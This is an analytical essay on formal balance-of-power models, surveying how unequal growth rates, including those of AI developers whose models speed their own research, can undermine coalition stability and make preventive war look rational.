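# Unequal growth rates and the stability of a balance of power

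## What do the classical stability results say, and what do they hold fixed?

In the simplest version of the balance of power, independent states can all survive without a government above them because the others combine against any state or alliance strong enough to threaten them. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, repeats a complaint that the phrase can mean a theory of conflict and coalitions, a description of the international system, the goals of leaders, or advice on how to get peace. In the 1980s, several political scientists tried to settle its meaning by modeling the idea as a game with explicit rules for who defeats whom, and proving when every player survives.

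Most of those proofs take the amount of power in the world as given. That simplification is reasonable if power changes slowly or everyone's grows at the same rate, but it is harder to justify if one actor's resources compound faster than everyone else's, as could happen to a state or company whose AI does its research.

### The static model

Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, model n actors who hold resources r1, r2, ..., rn, which add up to a total, R. "Resources" is a single quantity that stands for everything that makes an actor strong. For a state, this might be industry and soldiers; for a company that develops AI, it is roughly computing power, capital and research capability. An actor's share is its resources divided by R. Actors use their resources to compete for more resources, and whoever has more wins.

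Under the game's rules, any coalition with more than R/2 defeats everyone outside it and can take what they have, while two sides with exactly R/2 each are deadlocked. No court enforces agreements, and allies may later attack each other. Each actor puts survival first and gain second. Before joining an attack, it works out what game the survivors would play afterwards and whether it would be the next victim. Niou and Ordeshook call this foresight their critical assumption, and nearly everything below depends on it.

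An actor is predominant if it holds more than half of all resources, and so could defeat all the others combined. An actor is essential if it belongs to at least one majority coalition that would lose its majority if any member left. Suppose three actors hold 120, 100 and 80 units of resources. A majority is more than 150 of the 300 units, so any two actors have a majority together, but no actor has one alone. Each pair therefore needs both its members, and all three actors are essential.

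If four actors have 100, 90, 80 and 30, again none is predominant, but the smallest is not essential because no coalition needs it for a majority. Any two of the larger three have a majority without it, and adding it to any one of them gives at most 130, which is short of a majority.

Niou and Ordeshook distinguish two kinds of stability. System stability means that no actor can be eliminated. Resource stability is stricter and means that no actor or coalition can change the present division of resources. Van Belle describes a resource-stable system as "frozen". A frozen system is also system-stable, since no actor's holdings can fall to zero if they cannot fall at all. The reverse does not follow, because resources may change hands repeatedly in a system where every actor survives.

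The first theorem is that a system is stable exactly when every actor is essential. If no coalition needs an actor, the others can divide its resources among themselves without giving up a partner that any of them might later want. The actor with 30 is in this position. Under predominance, so is everyone except the predominant actor, which has more than half the resources and is therefore a majority by itself. It is more surprising that essential actors always survive, a result that depends on what an actor under threat can offer.

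The second theorem is that the division of resources is stable only when one actor holds exactly half. Suppose actor 1 has R/2. The others together also have R/2, which is not a majority, so no attack can succeed without actor 1. Actor 1 also needs a partner. Any gain would lift actor 1 above half, and it could then destroy the partner, so the partner refuses to join an attack that gives actor 1 a gain. Actor 1 has no reason to join an attack that leaves it at R/2, so no attack takes place.

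An equal division therefore meets the condition for freezing the system only when there are two actors, each with half. Three actors with 100 each are all essential and will all survive, but any two of them can threaten the third and extract something from it.

### Buying safety by giving resources away

In Niou and Ordeshook's model, an actor under threat can hand over part of its resources, and this transfer usually saves it. For example, suppose five actors hold resources of 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40. The total is 300, so a majority is anything over 150. The largest actor has a majority with any one of the others, since even 120 + 40 is 160, and loses it if that partner leaves. Every actor is therefore essential, and the theorem guarantees that all five survive.

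Suppose the largest actor and an actor with 50 units agree to destroy the last actor and split its 40 units, 25 to the larger partner and 15 to the smaller, which would produce (145, 65, 50, 40, 0). The last actor can make the largest a better offer by ceding it 30 units, which gives (150, 50, 50, 40, 10). The attack could not have given the largest actor more than 150 either, because no partner would knowingly help it past half of the total. Once it holds 150, the second theorem applies and the division stops changing. The last actor has lost three quarters of its units but is safe with the remaining 10.

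An actor secures itself by transferring enough resources to raise the recipient to R/2, here 150 − 120 = 30. It can do this alone and keep something only if its resources and the recipient's together exceed R/2, which is also the condition for the two to form a majority. Smaller actors may still be essential members of larger coalitions, but they have to make a counter-offer jointly with others. The actor with 30 in the earlier example cannot secure itself even by ceding everything to the actor with 100, which would then have only 130.

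Wagner (1986) discusses this manoeuvre in a note in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, crediting Robert Powell and Emerson Niou with independently pointing it out to him. He accepts that a victim does better by making such a transfer at once, if it can, but adds that the argument requires the other attacker to have no chance to respond. Given time, that attacker would make a counter-offer and join the victim against the would-be recipient. In the five-actor example, the other attacker could propose an alliance of all four smaller actors, which would have 180 units against 120. The example therefore requires the 30 units to change hands quickly, which is easier to imagine for money than for territory or factories.

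### How much depends on the details

Wagner's own model reaches similar conclusions by a different method. Niou and Ordeshook's 1986 paper uses cooperative game theory to analyze what coalitions could achieve. Wagner instead models a sequence of moves in which each player sees the earlier moves before choosing. He finds that systems with a fixed total can be stable with any number of actors from two to five, and that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number. Among his peaceful distributions, the more stable ones are unequal.

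His explanation of why victims survive is also slightly different. Attackers cannot stop each other from taking too much of the spoils, so an attacker who is falling behind has a reason to rescue the victim. Attackers who could commit to a fair split would have no reason to spare anyone, so a greater ability to make binding agreements may make the system less stable, contrary to much of the literature on cooperation.

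Niou and Ordeshook later also gave their theory a move-by-move form in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990). They claim only that a balance of power protects every state's sovereignty in at least one abstract world, which they compare to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

One half also has a special role in *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan 2003), a model that is not about states. Wealth is the only source of power in this game, and any coalition with more than half of it can take everything. If coalitions consider only the immediate gain, the only divisions that nobody can profitably overturn are those in which one player owns everything or two own half each. The stable set of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a less short-sighted solution concept, admits more divisions. No division in the set overturns another, and every division outside it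 is overturned by one inside. Jordan finds that the set consists of the divisions in which one player has half, together with equal splits among two, four, eight or any other power of two. An equal split among four players is therefore in Jordan's stable set, although four equal players are open to pressure in Niou and Ordeshook's game.

The results change more when power cannot be transferred. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) give each member of a ruling group a fixed amount of power. Members who together hold most of the power can eliminate the rest, and those who hold most of the remaining power can then do the same. Three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are safe. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two could then eliminate the weaker, so the weaker refuses to join.

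If a fourth member with power 10 is added, the three smaller members eliminate it, because they know they will be safe together once it is gone. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest member is eliminated instead. In both cases every member is essential in Niou and Ordeshook's sense, so their theorem implies that all four would survive. In the second case, for instance, the member with 2 could cede 1.5 to the member with 10, bringing it to exactly half of the total of 23, and keep 0.5. Survival in the classical result thus depends a good deal on the assumption that power is divisible and easy to transfer.

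The stability results depend just as much on the rule that the larger side always wins. In *Power Consolidation*, Polborn and Polborn (2025) replace this rule with a probability: an attacker of strength a beats a defender of strength d with probability a^α/(a^α + d^α), where α measures how reliably strength decides the outcome. With α = 2, a coalition with 55 percent of the power wins only about 60 percent of the time. As α becomes very large, the model approaches that of Acemoglu and colleagues.

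Under this rule a group of three is rarely stable. Stability requires substantial differences in power between all three members, and a contest that is neither too random nor too predictable. Members now sometimes join an attack knowing that they will fight their partner next, because they have a fair chance of winning that fight too. This seems a serious limit on applying the classical theorems to real conflicts, whose results are seldom certain.

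These models hold relative power fixed, which matters more for the question of growth than their differences. Polborn and Polborn state that relative power is constant in their model, unlike in theories where an expected shift in power causes war. In Zhang, Li and Mei (2025), *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks*, each country has a fixed number of units of power, which it divides between attacking enemies and protecting itself and its friends. When one country dominates, only that country is safe. Without a dominant country, every country may be in a precarious position in which attack and defence exactly cancel. Zhang and colleagues later let power change over time, but a country's growth then depends on how safe it is. They do not examine what happens when one country simply grows faster.

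### What the constant total leaves out

Fixing R has two consequences in the static model. The threshold R/2 stays constant, so a threatened actor knows exactly how much to cede. An actor that reaches half also stays there unless another actor gives it resources or takes some away.

The theorems depend only on actors' shares of the total resources, so they do not strictly need the total to be constant. If every actor's resources double, the same coalitions have majorities and the same actors are essential. Growth at a common rate, however fast, therefore does not affect the results. The theorems do need the assumption that shares change only when actors take resources from each other or give them away.

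In their 1989 book *The Balance of Power*, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose define a division of resources as stable if it can change only through differences in the vitality of economies. This is a sensible way to isolate the effects of coalitions and threats, but a system can then satisfy the definition while one member outgrows the rest. The book later adds growth in a two-period model. Its chapter *Preventive war* starts from the view, which it traces to Thucydides, that differences in growth rates cause conflict as much as the balance at any given moment does. Horowitz (2001), in *The Balance of Power*, also lists economic growth among the factors that may make the balancing mechanism fail, alongside uncertainty, offensive technology and rigid alliances. His model otherwise gives more optimistic results than Niou and Ordeshook's. Under some assumptions about who can help to deter a threat, countries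 are safe from losing any resources.

The arithmetic of unequal growth is simple, and it is easiest in terms of odds. If an actor's share is s, its odds are s/(1 − s), which is its own resources divided by everyone else's. Suppose that everyone else grows at a common continuous rate g and the actor grows at g plus some gap. After t years its resources have multiplied by e^((g + gap) × t) and theirs by e^(g × t). Dividing one by the other removes g:

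odds after t years = odds now × e^(gap × t)

An actor reaches half of all resources when its odds equal 1, so the time this takes is

years to half = ln((1 − s)/s) / gap

An actor with a 20 percent share has a quarter as much as all the others combined, so it must grow fourfold relative to them to reach half the total. If it grows 3 percentage points a year faster than they do, this takes (ln 4)/0.03, or about 46 years. If it grows 30 points faster, it takes about 4.6 years. Once its share exceeds half, the actor is predominant, and no coalition can defeat it under the rules of the static model.

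| Share now | Gap of 3 points a year | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.1 years | 29.4 years | 9.8 years |
| 10% | 73.2 years | 22.0 years | 7.3 years |
| 20% | 46.2 years | 13.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 40% | 13.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.4 years |

These figures use continuous growth rates. With ordinary annual percentages, the times are somewhat longer. For example, if the others grow at 2 percent a year and the actor at 32 percent, the actor needs about 5.4 years instead of 4.6. The formula also assumes that the gap in growth rates stays constant. Superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate rises, could shorten the time. The spread of the actor's technology to the others could lengthen it or prevent a majority.

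The time until the fast grower reaches a majority is inversely proportional to the growth gap but depends only logarithmically on its starting share, so its present size is a poor guide to how much time the others have. If the others destroyed half of its resources but left its growth rate alone, its odds would halve, which would delay its majority by ln 2/gap years whatever its starting share. That delay is 23 years at a gap of 3 points, but only 2.3 years at a gap of 30. Cutting the gap from 30 points to 3 would make the wait ten times as long without destroying any resources.

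The change in share may also give little political warning. With the 30-point gap, the actor that starts at 20 percent has about 25 percent after one year, 31 percent after two, 38 percent after three, 45 percent after four and 53 percent after five. Through the first four years the others together still have a majority, and nobody is predominant by a static measure of the balance.

If the largest of the five actors with (120, 50, 50, 40, 40) grows 3 percentage points faster than the others, it would need about 13.5 years to raise its share from 40 percent to half on its own. It reaches half at once if the last actor, under threat, cedes 30 units to it. The last actor can't turn to another protector, since giving all 40 of its units to one of the actors with 50 would bring that actor to only 90. In the static model, the resulting division, (150, 50, 50, 40, 10), is frozen, but with the 3-point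 growth gap the largest actor has 50.7 percent of all resources a year later.

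## Can a coalition always stop a faster grower in the formal models?

In the five-actor example, the actor that reaches 50.7 percent can use all its resources in a fight even while they compound. Growth usually involves a trade-off, because a state that puts money into factories has less for soldiers until the factories pay off, and its rivals can take advantage of that. Niou and Ordeshook (1987), in *Preventive War and the Balance of Power*, add this trade-off to their earlier game. In their model, countries that start from a stable balance can always keep any one of them from becoming predominant later, and only some of the ways to do so involve war. Countries may still fail to do so, and Niou and Ordeshook give the example of the Chinese state of Qin, which had conquered its six rivals by 221 BC.

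### Why growth leaves a country exposed

The model has two periods. In the first, each country divides its resources between investment and a reserve, and only the reserve can fight. In the second, the investments have paid off and the countries play the static game with whatever they now have. A country that starts with r and invests x has

resources in period two = r + w × x

where w is the growth factor. With w = 4, each invested unit comes back with four more. *Preventive war*, the later book chapter on the same subject, quotes the political scientist Robert Keohane, who calls the choice between investing power resources and consuming them a perennial issue of foreign policy.

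Security limits how much a country can invest, because a country with too small a reserve is no longer essential in the first period. In one of Niou and Ordeshook's examples, four countries, A, B, C and D, start with (120, 80, 60, 40). Each invests whatever it has above 40 and keeps 40 in reserve. Any three countries then have a majority of the reserves and no two do, which makes all four essential.

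If A invested 10 more and kept only 30, B and C would have 80 of the remaining 150, which is a majority, and no majority would need A. A would then be the easiest victim, despite being the largest country in the system. D faces the same constraint, but it starts with only 40 and so cannot safely invest anything.

With w = 4 for everyone, the second period looks like this:

| Country | Start | Invested | Reserve | Period two |
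|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 80 | 40 | 440 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 40 | 240 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 40 | 140 |
| D | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A now has 440 of 860 units, just over half, although it started with 40 percent and earns the same return as everyone else. Its total has grown almost fourfold, while D's has not grown at all, because the need for security ties up all of D's resources but only a third of A's.

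A has 120 + 80w in the second period, and the other three together have 180 + 60w, so A's total is larger once w exceeds 3. Below that, the others' head start outweighs A's larger investment.

Unequal growth factors can do the same thing with much lower returns. Suppose, in an example that is not in the paper, that only A, B and C exist, with resources of (120, 100, 80), and that they invest (100, 60, 60). This leaves reserves of (20, 40, 20). B has exactly half of the reserves, so by the static theorem no attack takes place. If B and C have a growth factor of 1, they end up with 160 and 140, or 300 in total. A ends up with 120 + 100w, where w is its own growth factor, so if w exceeds 1.8, A becomes predominant and B and C cannot defeat it.

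### What the others can do while they have a majority

In Niou and Ordeshook's Remark 7, one country already has exactly half of all resources, and the others can forbid it to invest at all. If they keep everything in reserve and the large country invests even one unit, the others have a majority of the resources available for fighting.

This changes the outcome of the five-actor example, which ended with (150, 50, 50, 40, 10). If growth requires investment, the largest actor cannot safely begin to grow, and the division may stay frozen. But the others also give up their own growth, because they have to hold back all 150 of their units. If they invested any of them while the largest actor did not invest, it would have the majority.

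Remark 8 is the more general result that no country need become predominant in the second period if the first is stable. A's extra resources arrive in period two, but its investment is visible in period one, when A has 120 units and the others have 180. The others can then threaten to destroy A unless it accepts terms that keep it below a majority in period two. They can't make this threat in period two, because their 420 units would lose to A's 440. A coalition therefore has to act while it still has the majority, before A can dominate anyone.

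The terms need not be harsh. In the four-country example, limiting A's investment to 75, instead of the 80 it would choose, leaves A with 420 units in period two, exactly half of the total, and the other countries give up nothing.

A second peaceful solution is for all four countries to keep smaller reserves. If each kept 30 instead of 40, all would still be essential. A would invest 90 and the other three would invest 90 between them, so no common growth factor could give A a majority. But no country can safely cut its reserve first, because a country that holds 30 while the others hold 40 is no longer essential.

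War is also possible. B, C and D could destroy A, the obvious target, and split its 120 units equally, which would leave them with (120, 100, 80) and make B the new leader. Niou and Ordeshook point out that the coalition that prevents predominance may instead include the largest country and attack the smallest. In their example, A joins B and C against D, and B and C take 20 units each, which also produces (120, 100, 80) but keeps A in front. If A, B and C then invest (100, 60, 60) and w is 4, they have (520, 340, 320) in period two. The paper prints 420 for the first number, but its own formula gives 520. A does not predominate with either figure, since even 520 is only 44 percent of the total.

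D's resources matter less here than B and C's new ability to invest their own. Together they invest 120 units against A's 100, so a common growth factor cannot give A a majority. If the three survivors each kept 80 in reserve, as the earlier pattern would suggest, only A and B could invest, and the result would be (280, 180, 80). A would then be predominant even though D had been destroyed. The war is therefore useful only if the survivors also agree to run down their reserves.

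D cannot save itself by ceding 30 units to A, as it would in the static game. That transfer would give (150, 80, 60, 10). A would have half the total at once, but B, C and D could then forbid it to invest, and it would stay at 150. If A instead joins the attack on D, it can expect 520. With a high enough return on investment, A may prefer freedom to grow over any transfer D can offer. The transfers that protect small actors in the static theory could therefore stop protecting them when growth is fast.

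When growth factors differ, it also matters which country the coalition attacks. Attacking A and attacking D lead to the same three holdings, so with a common growth factor the choice would make no difference afterwards. Suppose instead that A's growth factor is 1.9 and everyone else's is 1. If the coalition destroys D, which is no threat to B and C, then A, which is a threat, has 310 of the 610 units in period two. Remark 8 still holds, because B and C have 180 of the 300 units beforehand and could demand that A invest less, but they have to know A's growth factor to see the need for this.

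### Qin and its six rivals

Remark 8 is a claim about what countries can do, so a single conquest does not refute it. Qin's conquest is still hard to explain, because its rivals had more than a century to stop it. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui 2004) compares Qin's success with the failure of every attempt to dominate Europe between 1495 and 1815. In the mid-fourth century BC, Qin was weaker than the other great powers and had lost territory to its neighbour Wei. From 356 BC it introduced reforms that let its officials reach individual households. It gave land to registered men, taxed almost everything above subsistence and conscripted everyone it could.

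In the three centuries before the reforms, Qin began 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. In the 135 years after the reforms, it began 51 of 95 and won 47 of those. By 257 BC it occupied about half of the system's territory. Hui judges that from then on the other six states together could not match it.

Qin's six rivals could have matched it earlier, and sometimes they tried. In *Balancing in Ancient China*, Qi Haixia lists eight coalitions against Qin, shown below with her judgement of whether each succeeded. One of the six rivals was a state also called Qi.

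| Date (BC) | Members | Absent | Successful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | Wei, Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu | Qi | No |
| 298–296 | Qi, Han, Wei | Zhao, Chu, Yan | Yes |
| 294–286 | Han, Wei | Qi, Zhao, Chu, Yan | No |
| 287 | Qi, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | Chu | Yes |
| 274 | Qi, Wei | Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu | No |
| 259–257 | Chu, Wei, Zhao | Han, Yan, Qi | Yes |
| 247 | Wei, Chu, Han, Yan, Zhao | Qi | Yes |
| 241 | Chu, Zhao, Wei, Han, Yan | Qi | No |

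No coalition included all six rivals, and two of the five members of the 318 BC coalition sent no troops. Niou and Ordeshook date the last coalition to 247 BC, six years before the last one in the table, and Hui agrees that no alliance was effective after 247. Success also means much less here than in the model, because the coalitions won battles and recovered land but never left Qin unable to try again.

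The two historians of the case, Hui and Qi Haixia, disagree about why the other states failed to stop Qin. Hui stresses that they rarely resisted together, counting only eight allied responses to Qin's 51 wars. Qi Haixia replies, in effect, that they did balance, but put their full effort into the wrong targets. Coalitions crushed Wei in the 340s and the state of Qi in 284 BC, and Qin joined the attack on Qi. In her view, the others reacted most strongly when a state tried to annex all of another great power, and for a long time Qin was careful to take only cities and strips of territory.

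Her own table gives this limited support. Four of the five coalitions against a state that had tried to annex a large rival succeeded, compared with three of the six against a state that had not. With only eleven cases, one different outcome would change these success rates considerably. Misjudgement also cannot explain the whole period. Hui thinks it was unclear until 284 BC which state was the greatest threat, since Qin had caught up with Qi only four years earlier. After 284 it was clear, and by her account the other states still had more than 25 years before Qin held half the territory. Yet in 279 BC Zhao agreed to a peace that left Qin free to attack Chu, which lost the western half of its land.

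Qin is also an imperfect test of a theory about growth. Its reforms let it extract more from its own population, which resembles a higher growth factor. But much of its rise came from conquest, which a coalition should be able to prevent even in the static theory. And half of the territory does not necessarily mean half of the power. The alliance of 247 BC, formed ten years after Qin reached that share of the territory, still drove its army back to the Yellow River. Hui accepts that the outcome may have been open until Qin broke up that alliance.

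### The assumptions behind Remark 8

The most obvious difference between Qin's rivals and the countries in the model is that the rivals found it hard to work together. Niou and Ordeshook's countries cannot make binding agreements, but they can find the right coalition and agree on its terms without delay or difficulty. Qin's rivals fought each other in 27 of the 95 great-power wars after 356 BC, often over land that one of them had just lost. Qin also paid to keep them apart. After its defeat in 247 BC, it bribed officials at the court of Wei to spread a rumour that the allied commander wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

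A coalition can spare fewer members as the leader grows. Suppose a leader faces six rivals of equal size. Under the majority rule, which treats an absent rival as a possible opponent, the coalition can do without two of them while the leader's share is below 25 percent, and without one while it is below 40 percent. After that it needs all six. If the leader starts at 20 percent and grows 30 percentage points a year faster than the others, the coalition can spare two members for about the first year and one member until 3.3 years have passed. Even with all six members, it loses its majority after 4.6 years. The need for every rival to join may therefore make the coalition unworkable well before it becomes too weak.

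States and companies that develop AI would also have to overcome rivalries to form a coalition, but nothing about the technology makes this uniquely difficult. Speed does make it harder, because it leaves them less time to persuade a reluctant member.

A two-period model makes the decision unrealistically clear, because everyone in it knows that the first period is the last chance to act. In a longer contest, the others can usually wait another year and still have a majority, and each can hope that someone else will take on the burden of resisting.

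More periods may also make peace harder to keep. Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, model any number of countries whose strength changes over time, partly at random and partly through how much they consume. They find that if countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and soon spreads to the rest, whereas Remark 8 allows peaceful bargains. For less patient countries, peace is easier when they are equally strong or when something preserves the existing inequalities. A lasting growth gap is hard to reconcile with either condition. Adding countries has no consistent effect, so having more potential allies does not reliably help.

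AI research seems likely to violate the two-period assumption badly. If AI models help build better AI models, the return on investment may rise from one round to the next, and a growth factor measured in the first round would understate the later ones. The others could agree on a limit that keeps the leader below half next year but not the year after.

The assumption of full information is also doubtful. In the three-country illustration, the balance survives a growth factor of 1.7 but not one of 1.9. Qin's neighbours could see which cities had fallen, but a company's research productivity is much harder to observe, and its rivals would need to estimate it before the results appeared. A leader also has reason to understate it, because the coalition's best moment to act is while the leader still looks manageable.

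AI research capability departs furthest from the model's assumption that resources are transferable. Niou and Ordeshook's later paper, *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), assumes an "infinitely divisible resource". Chips and money are close enough to this. But the owner of a trained model or a research method can give it away and still have it, and it is worth nothing to a recipient that already has something better. An actor that has fallen behind in AI might therefore have no useful capability to offer the leader, even if it has computing power or capital.

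Copying can also help the coalition. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, argues that captured territory stays under the conqueror's control, but even decisive leads in AI may be temporary because of espionage, independent discovery or the spread of models. One of its examples is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released smaller models distilled from a larger one, meaning that they learned from its outputs.

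In terms of the two-period model, diffusion of this kind raises the other countries' growth factor. If B and C in the three-country illustration had a factor of 1.1 instead of 1, A would need more than 1.92 to become predominant, so 1.9 would no longer be enough. This would restrain A without taking anything from it, but only if the others copy fast enough, and a leader that understands the danger will try to prevent the copying.

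Copying could also remove a protection that victims have in the static theory, where an attacker who expects a poor share of the spoils may rescue the victim. If every attacker could take a full copy of the victim's models, none of them would need to fall behind, and perhaps nobody would have a reason to defend the victim.

Remark 8 also requires that investing leave the grower vulnerable. Resources being used to build a factory, for example, cannot be used to fight. But computing power used for AI research could perhaps be switched quickly to cyberdefence, in which case a leader in AI would give up little security by investing. The others would then lose the leverage that Remark 7 gives them, even over an actor with exactly half of all resources.

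The others might still be able to interfere with the leader's research directly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues against a race to build human-level AI, suggests that attacks, or the threat of them, can keep a leading developer from rushing ahead. An attacker may not need a majority, or even a partner, to do damage, which would put the others in a better position than in Niou and Ordeshook's model. But the paper also acknowledges that developers may use AI to secure their systems against cyberattack, and that nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attack or defence. If it favours defence, the leader's research would protect the leader as well as help it grow, and a coalition with most of the world's resources could still have no good way to use them against it.

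## When does a growth gap make war now look better than peace?

A coalition that can still defeat a faster-growing state would usually gain more from a deal than from war, because war destroys wealth that the two sides could share. Most formal work on war therefore treats war as a bargaining failure, and tries to explain why the sides do not agree beforehand to roughly the terms that fighting would have produced.

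Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100. One has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting would give that side 48 on average and its opponent 32, so any peaceful division that gives the first side between 48 and 68 is at least as good for both. Using a model without growth, *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) found that bargaining never breaks down if power is constant and both sides have full information, however unequal the two sides are. *Multilateral War Bargaining* (Krainin 2014), which also leaves out growth, reached the same conclusion for three players, although the threat of war still shapes their alliances.

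Uncertainty may still cause wars, because a side that does not know how strong or determined its opponent is may offer too little to prevent a fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, accepts that this explains part of many wars but doubts that it explains all of them. Seventy of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting the two sides usually know each other's strength well. Britain also became less willing to make concessions to Hitler as it grew surer of his aims. If ignorance had caused the Second World War in Europe, better information should have led Britain to concede whatever he wanted.

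The alternative explanation is the commitment problem, which James Fearon described in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. A side whose power is rising wants to avoid war while it is weak, so it would promise its opponent a generous share of future benefits. But nobody can enforce the promise, and once the rising side is strong, it can threaten war to get better terms. The declining side foresees this, and if the later terms look bad enough, it starts a preventive war while its chances are still good, even though it knows its opponent's strength exactly and does not expect an attack.

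### How large a shift is enough

Powell's version of the argument gives an exact condition. Suppose the two sides share benefits worth 1 each year, and let p(t) be the rising side's chance of winning a war in year t. The winner takes all the benefits from then on, except for a fraction d that the war destroys permanently. A benefit next year is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now.

With δ = 0.98, the whole future is worth 50 years of benefits at today's value, so a d of 0.2 is equivalent to losing ten of those years. A war that wiped out one year's benefits but didn't affect later years would have a d of only 0.02. A very destructive war may therefore have a small d if recovery is quick.

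If the declining side fights now, it can expect

(1 − p(t)) × (1 − d)/(1 − δ)

The best peaceful offer it could believe is worth

1 + δ × (1 − p(t+1) × (1 − d))/(1 − δ)

The first term is everything there is to share this year. The second is the most that the rising side can credibly promise from next year on, because it will never accept less than it could then get by fighting. The declining side prefers war if the first expression is larger than the second, which simplifies to

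δp(t+1) − p(t) > d/(1 − d)

The left side is roughly the shift in power over one year, and the right side depends only on how destructive the war is. With d = 0.2, the right side equals 0.25, so the rising side's chance of winning would have to rise by about 25 percentage points in one year.

Powell shows that the same threshold applies to surprise attacks. If attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a side's chance of winning by more than d/(1 − d), two patient sides cannot keep the peace, because a side that chooses to talk gives its opponent the advantage. The threshold also applies when the disputed object is itself a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. In the model, concessions that change the balance gradually do not cause war, but a single concession that shifts the chance of winning by more than d/(1 − d) can. Advanced chips may be similar for AI actors,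 since the side that gets them can use them to grow.

Ordinary economic growth alone would seldom shift power between states fast enough to meet this condition, so it looks too slow to cause preventive war. Even if a state's chance of winning rose by 7 percentage points in a single year, the condition would hold only if the war destroyed less than about 6 percent of all future benefits.

### Slow shifts that continue for years

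Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, shows that this conclusion is too reassuring. The declining side has no reason to look only one year ahead. If peace lasts for T years, the most that the rising side can offer is everything during those years and, after that, everything above what it could then get by fighting. The same algebra gives

δ^T × p(t+T) − p(t) > d/(1 − d)

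If this condition holds for at least one future date, peace cannot last until that date. When T = 1, it is the same as Powell's condition, so it covers every case that his does and also many slower shifts in power. Krainin presents the condition as a link between the commitment problem and power transition theory, which associates major wars with a challenger's long rise.

Suppose the rising side has a 30 percent chance of winning now and gains 3 points a year for 15 years, until it reaches 75 percent. With δ = 0.98 and d = 0.2, the one-year condition fails because 0.98 × 0.33 − 0.30 is only 0.023, far below the threshold of 0.25. Over 15 years, the left side is 0.98^15 × 0.75 − 0.30, or 0.254, just above the threshold.

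If the declining side fights at once, it gets an average of 0.560 a year over the whole future. The most generous possible peace gives it everything for 15 years and 0.40 a year afterwards, which averages 0.557. The declining side would therefore reject even this offer, because it would get too little after the first 15 years.

The result in this example is sensitive to small changes. The condition would fail if the rise stopped after 14 years, if the war destroyed 21 percent of the benefits instead of 20, or if δ were 0.97. If the rising side agreed to stop at a 74 percent chance of winning instead of 75, the declining side would no longer gain by attacking. But such an agreement is also a promise about the future, and the declining side can rely on it only if it would notice a breach in time to respond.

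### What faster compounding changes

The static model's growth arithmetic can provide the values of p. Suppose one actor holds 20 percent of all resources, everyone else acts together, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of resources. For δ = 0.98, the table gives the largest fraction of future benefits that a war could destroy with each condition still met today.

| Growth gap | One-year condition | Long-run condition | Date that matters most |
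|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points a year | 0.1% | 0.9% | 22 years ahead |
| 10 points | 1.2% | 20% | 28 years ahead |
| 30 points | 4.5% | 34% | 13 years ahead |
| 100 points | 16% | 40% | 5 years ahead |

With a gap of 3 points, the declining side would lose more from almost any war than it could save, because the shift takes decades and that side discounts the distant future. With a gap of 30 points, the others would prefer a war that destroyed a third of all future benefits to any peace the grower could credibly offer, even though the grower holds only a fifth of the resources today. Checking only the one-year condition would miss nearly all of this danger.

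If a war destroys at least half of all future benefits, d/(1 − d) is at least 1. No shift in the odds can exceed 1, so neither condition can hold, no matter how fast one side grows. Nuclear war might be this destructive, which would make preventive war between nuclear states irrational in the model. An attack on a company's data centres would presumably destroy much less of the attackers' future benefits.

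The table assumes that a change in resources only changes the odds of winning. If the larger side always wins, as in Niou and Ordeshook's model, the grower's chance of winning is zero until it has a majority and then jumps to one. In the last year before the jump, even Powell's one-year condition holds for any war that destroys less than about 49 percent of future benefits. Niou and Ordeshook still find peaceful solutions because their countries can bargain over investment, whereas Powell's condition takes the shift in power as given. War therefore depends heavily on whether the other countries can get the grower to slow down, as well as on how they divide the benefits of its growth.

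Krainin also finds that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning will stay at 30 percent for five years and then begin to climb. Both sides gain by postponing the war, because in the meantime they can share what it would have destroyed, and the declining side can still attack just before the climb begins. Superexponential growth could produce a similar pattern. A long quiet period would then be weak evidence of lasting peace, since the most dangerous time would be shortly before the point at which rivals expect growth to accelerate.

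Powell also describes a cause of war that requires no shift in power. A state defending the status quo has to keep paying for the forces that deter an attack, and this may cost more in the long run than trying to eliminate the threat. He does not apply the argument to growth, but it seems stronger against a faster-growing rival, because the other states would have to spend a rising share of their resources on deterrence to keep the same odds.

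These calculations also treat each side as a single decision maker. A dissertation on the same problem, *Commitment and conflict*, compares a long-lived dictator with a democracy whose voters can replace their leader. In its model, a democracy with forward-looking voters is always peaceful, but one with short-sighted voters may start a preventive war. Even dictators who care about their country's welfare may cause war if the initial division of resources is very unequal.

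### When there are several rivals

*Commitment and conflict* adds a third actor to the bargaining model and finds that shifts in power may cause war when they lead actors to switch allies. The alliances can also differ from those the same three actors would form if power were constant. Today's coalition may therefore be a poor guide to who will fight together once one member starts to outgrow the rest.

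Krainin and Wiseman's finding that patient countries end up at war has a close parallel among firms. In *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, Wiseman (2016) studies firms that could keep prices high together but could also cut them until their rivals go bankrupt. He shows how fluctuating financial strength can lead to a price war that at most one firm survives. A financially strong firm is more likely to survive, and the last survivor becomes a monopolist.

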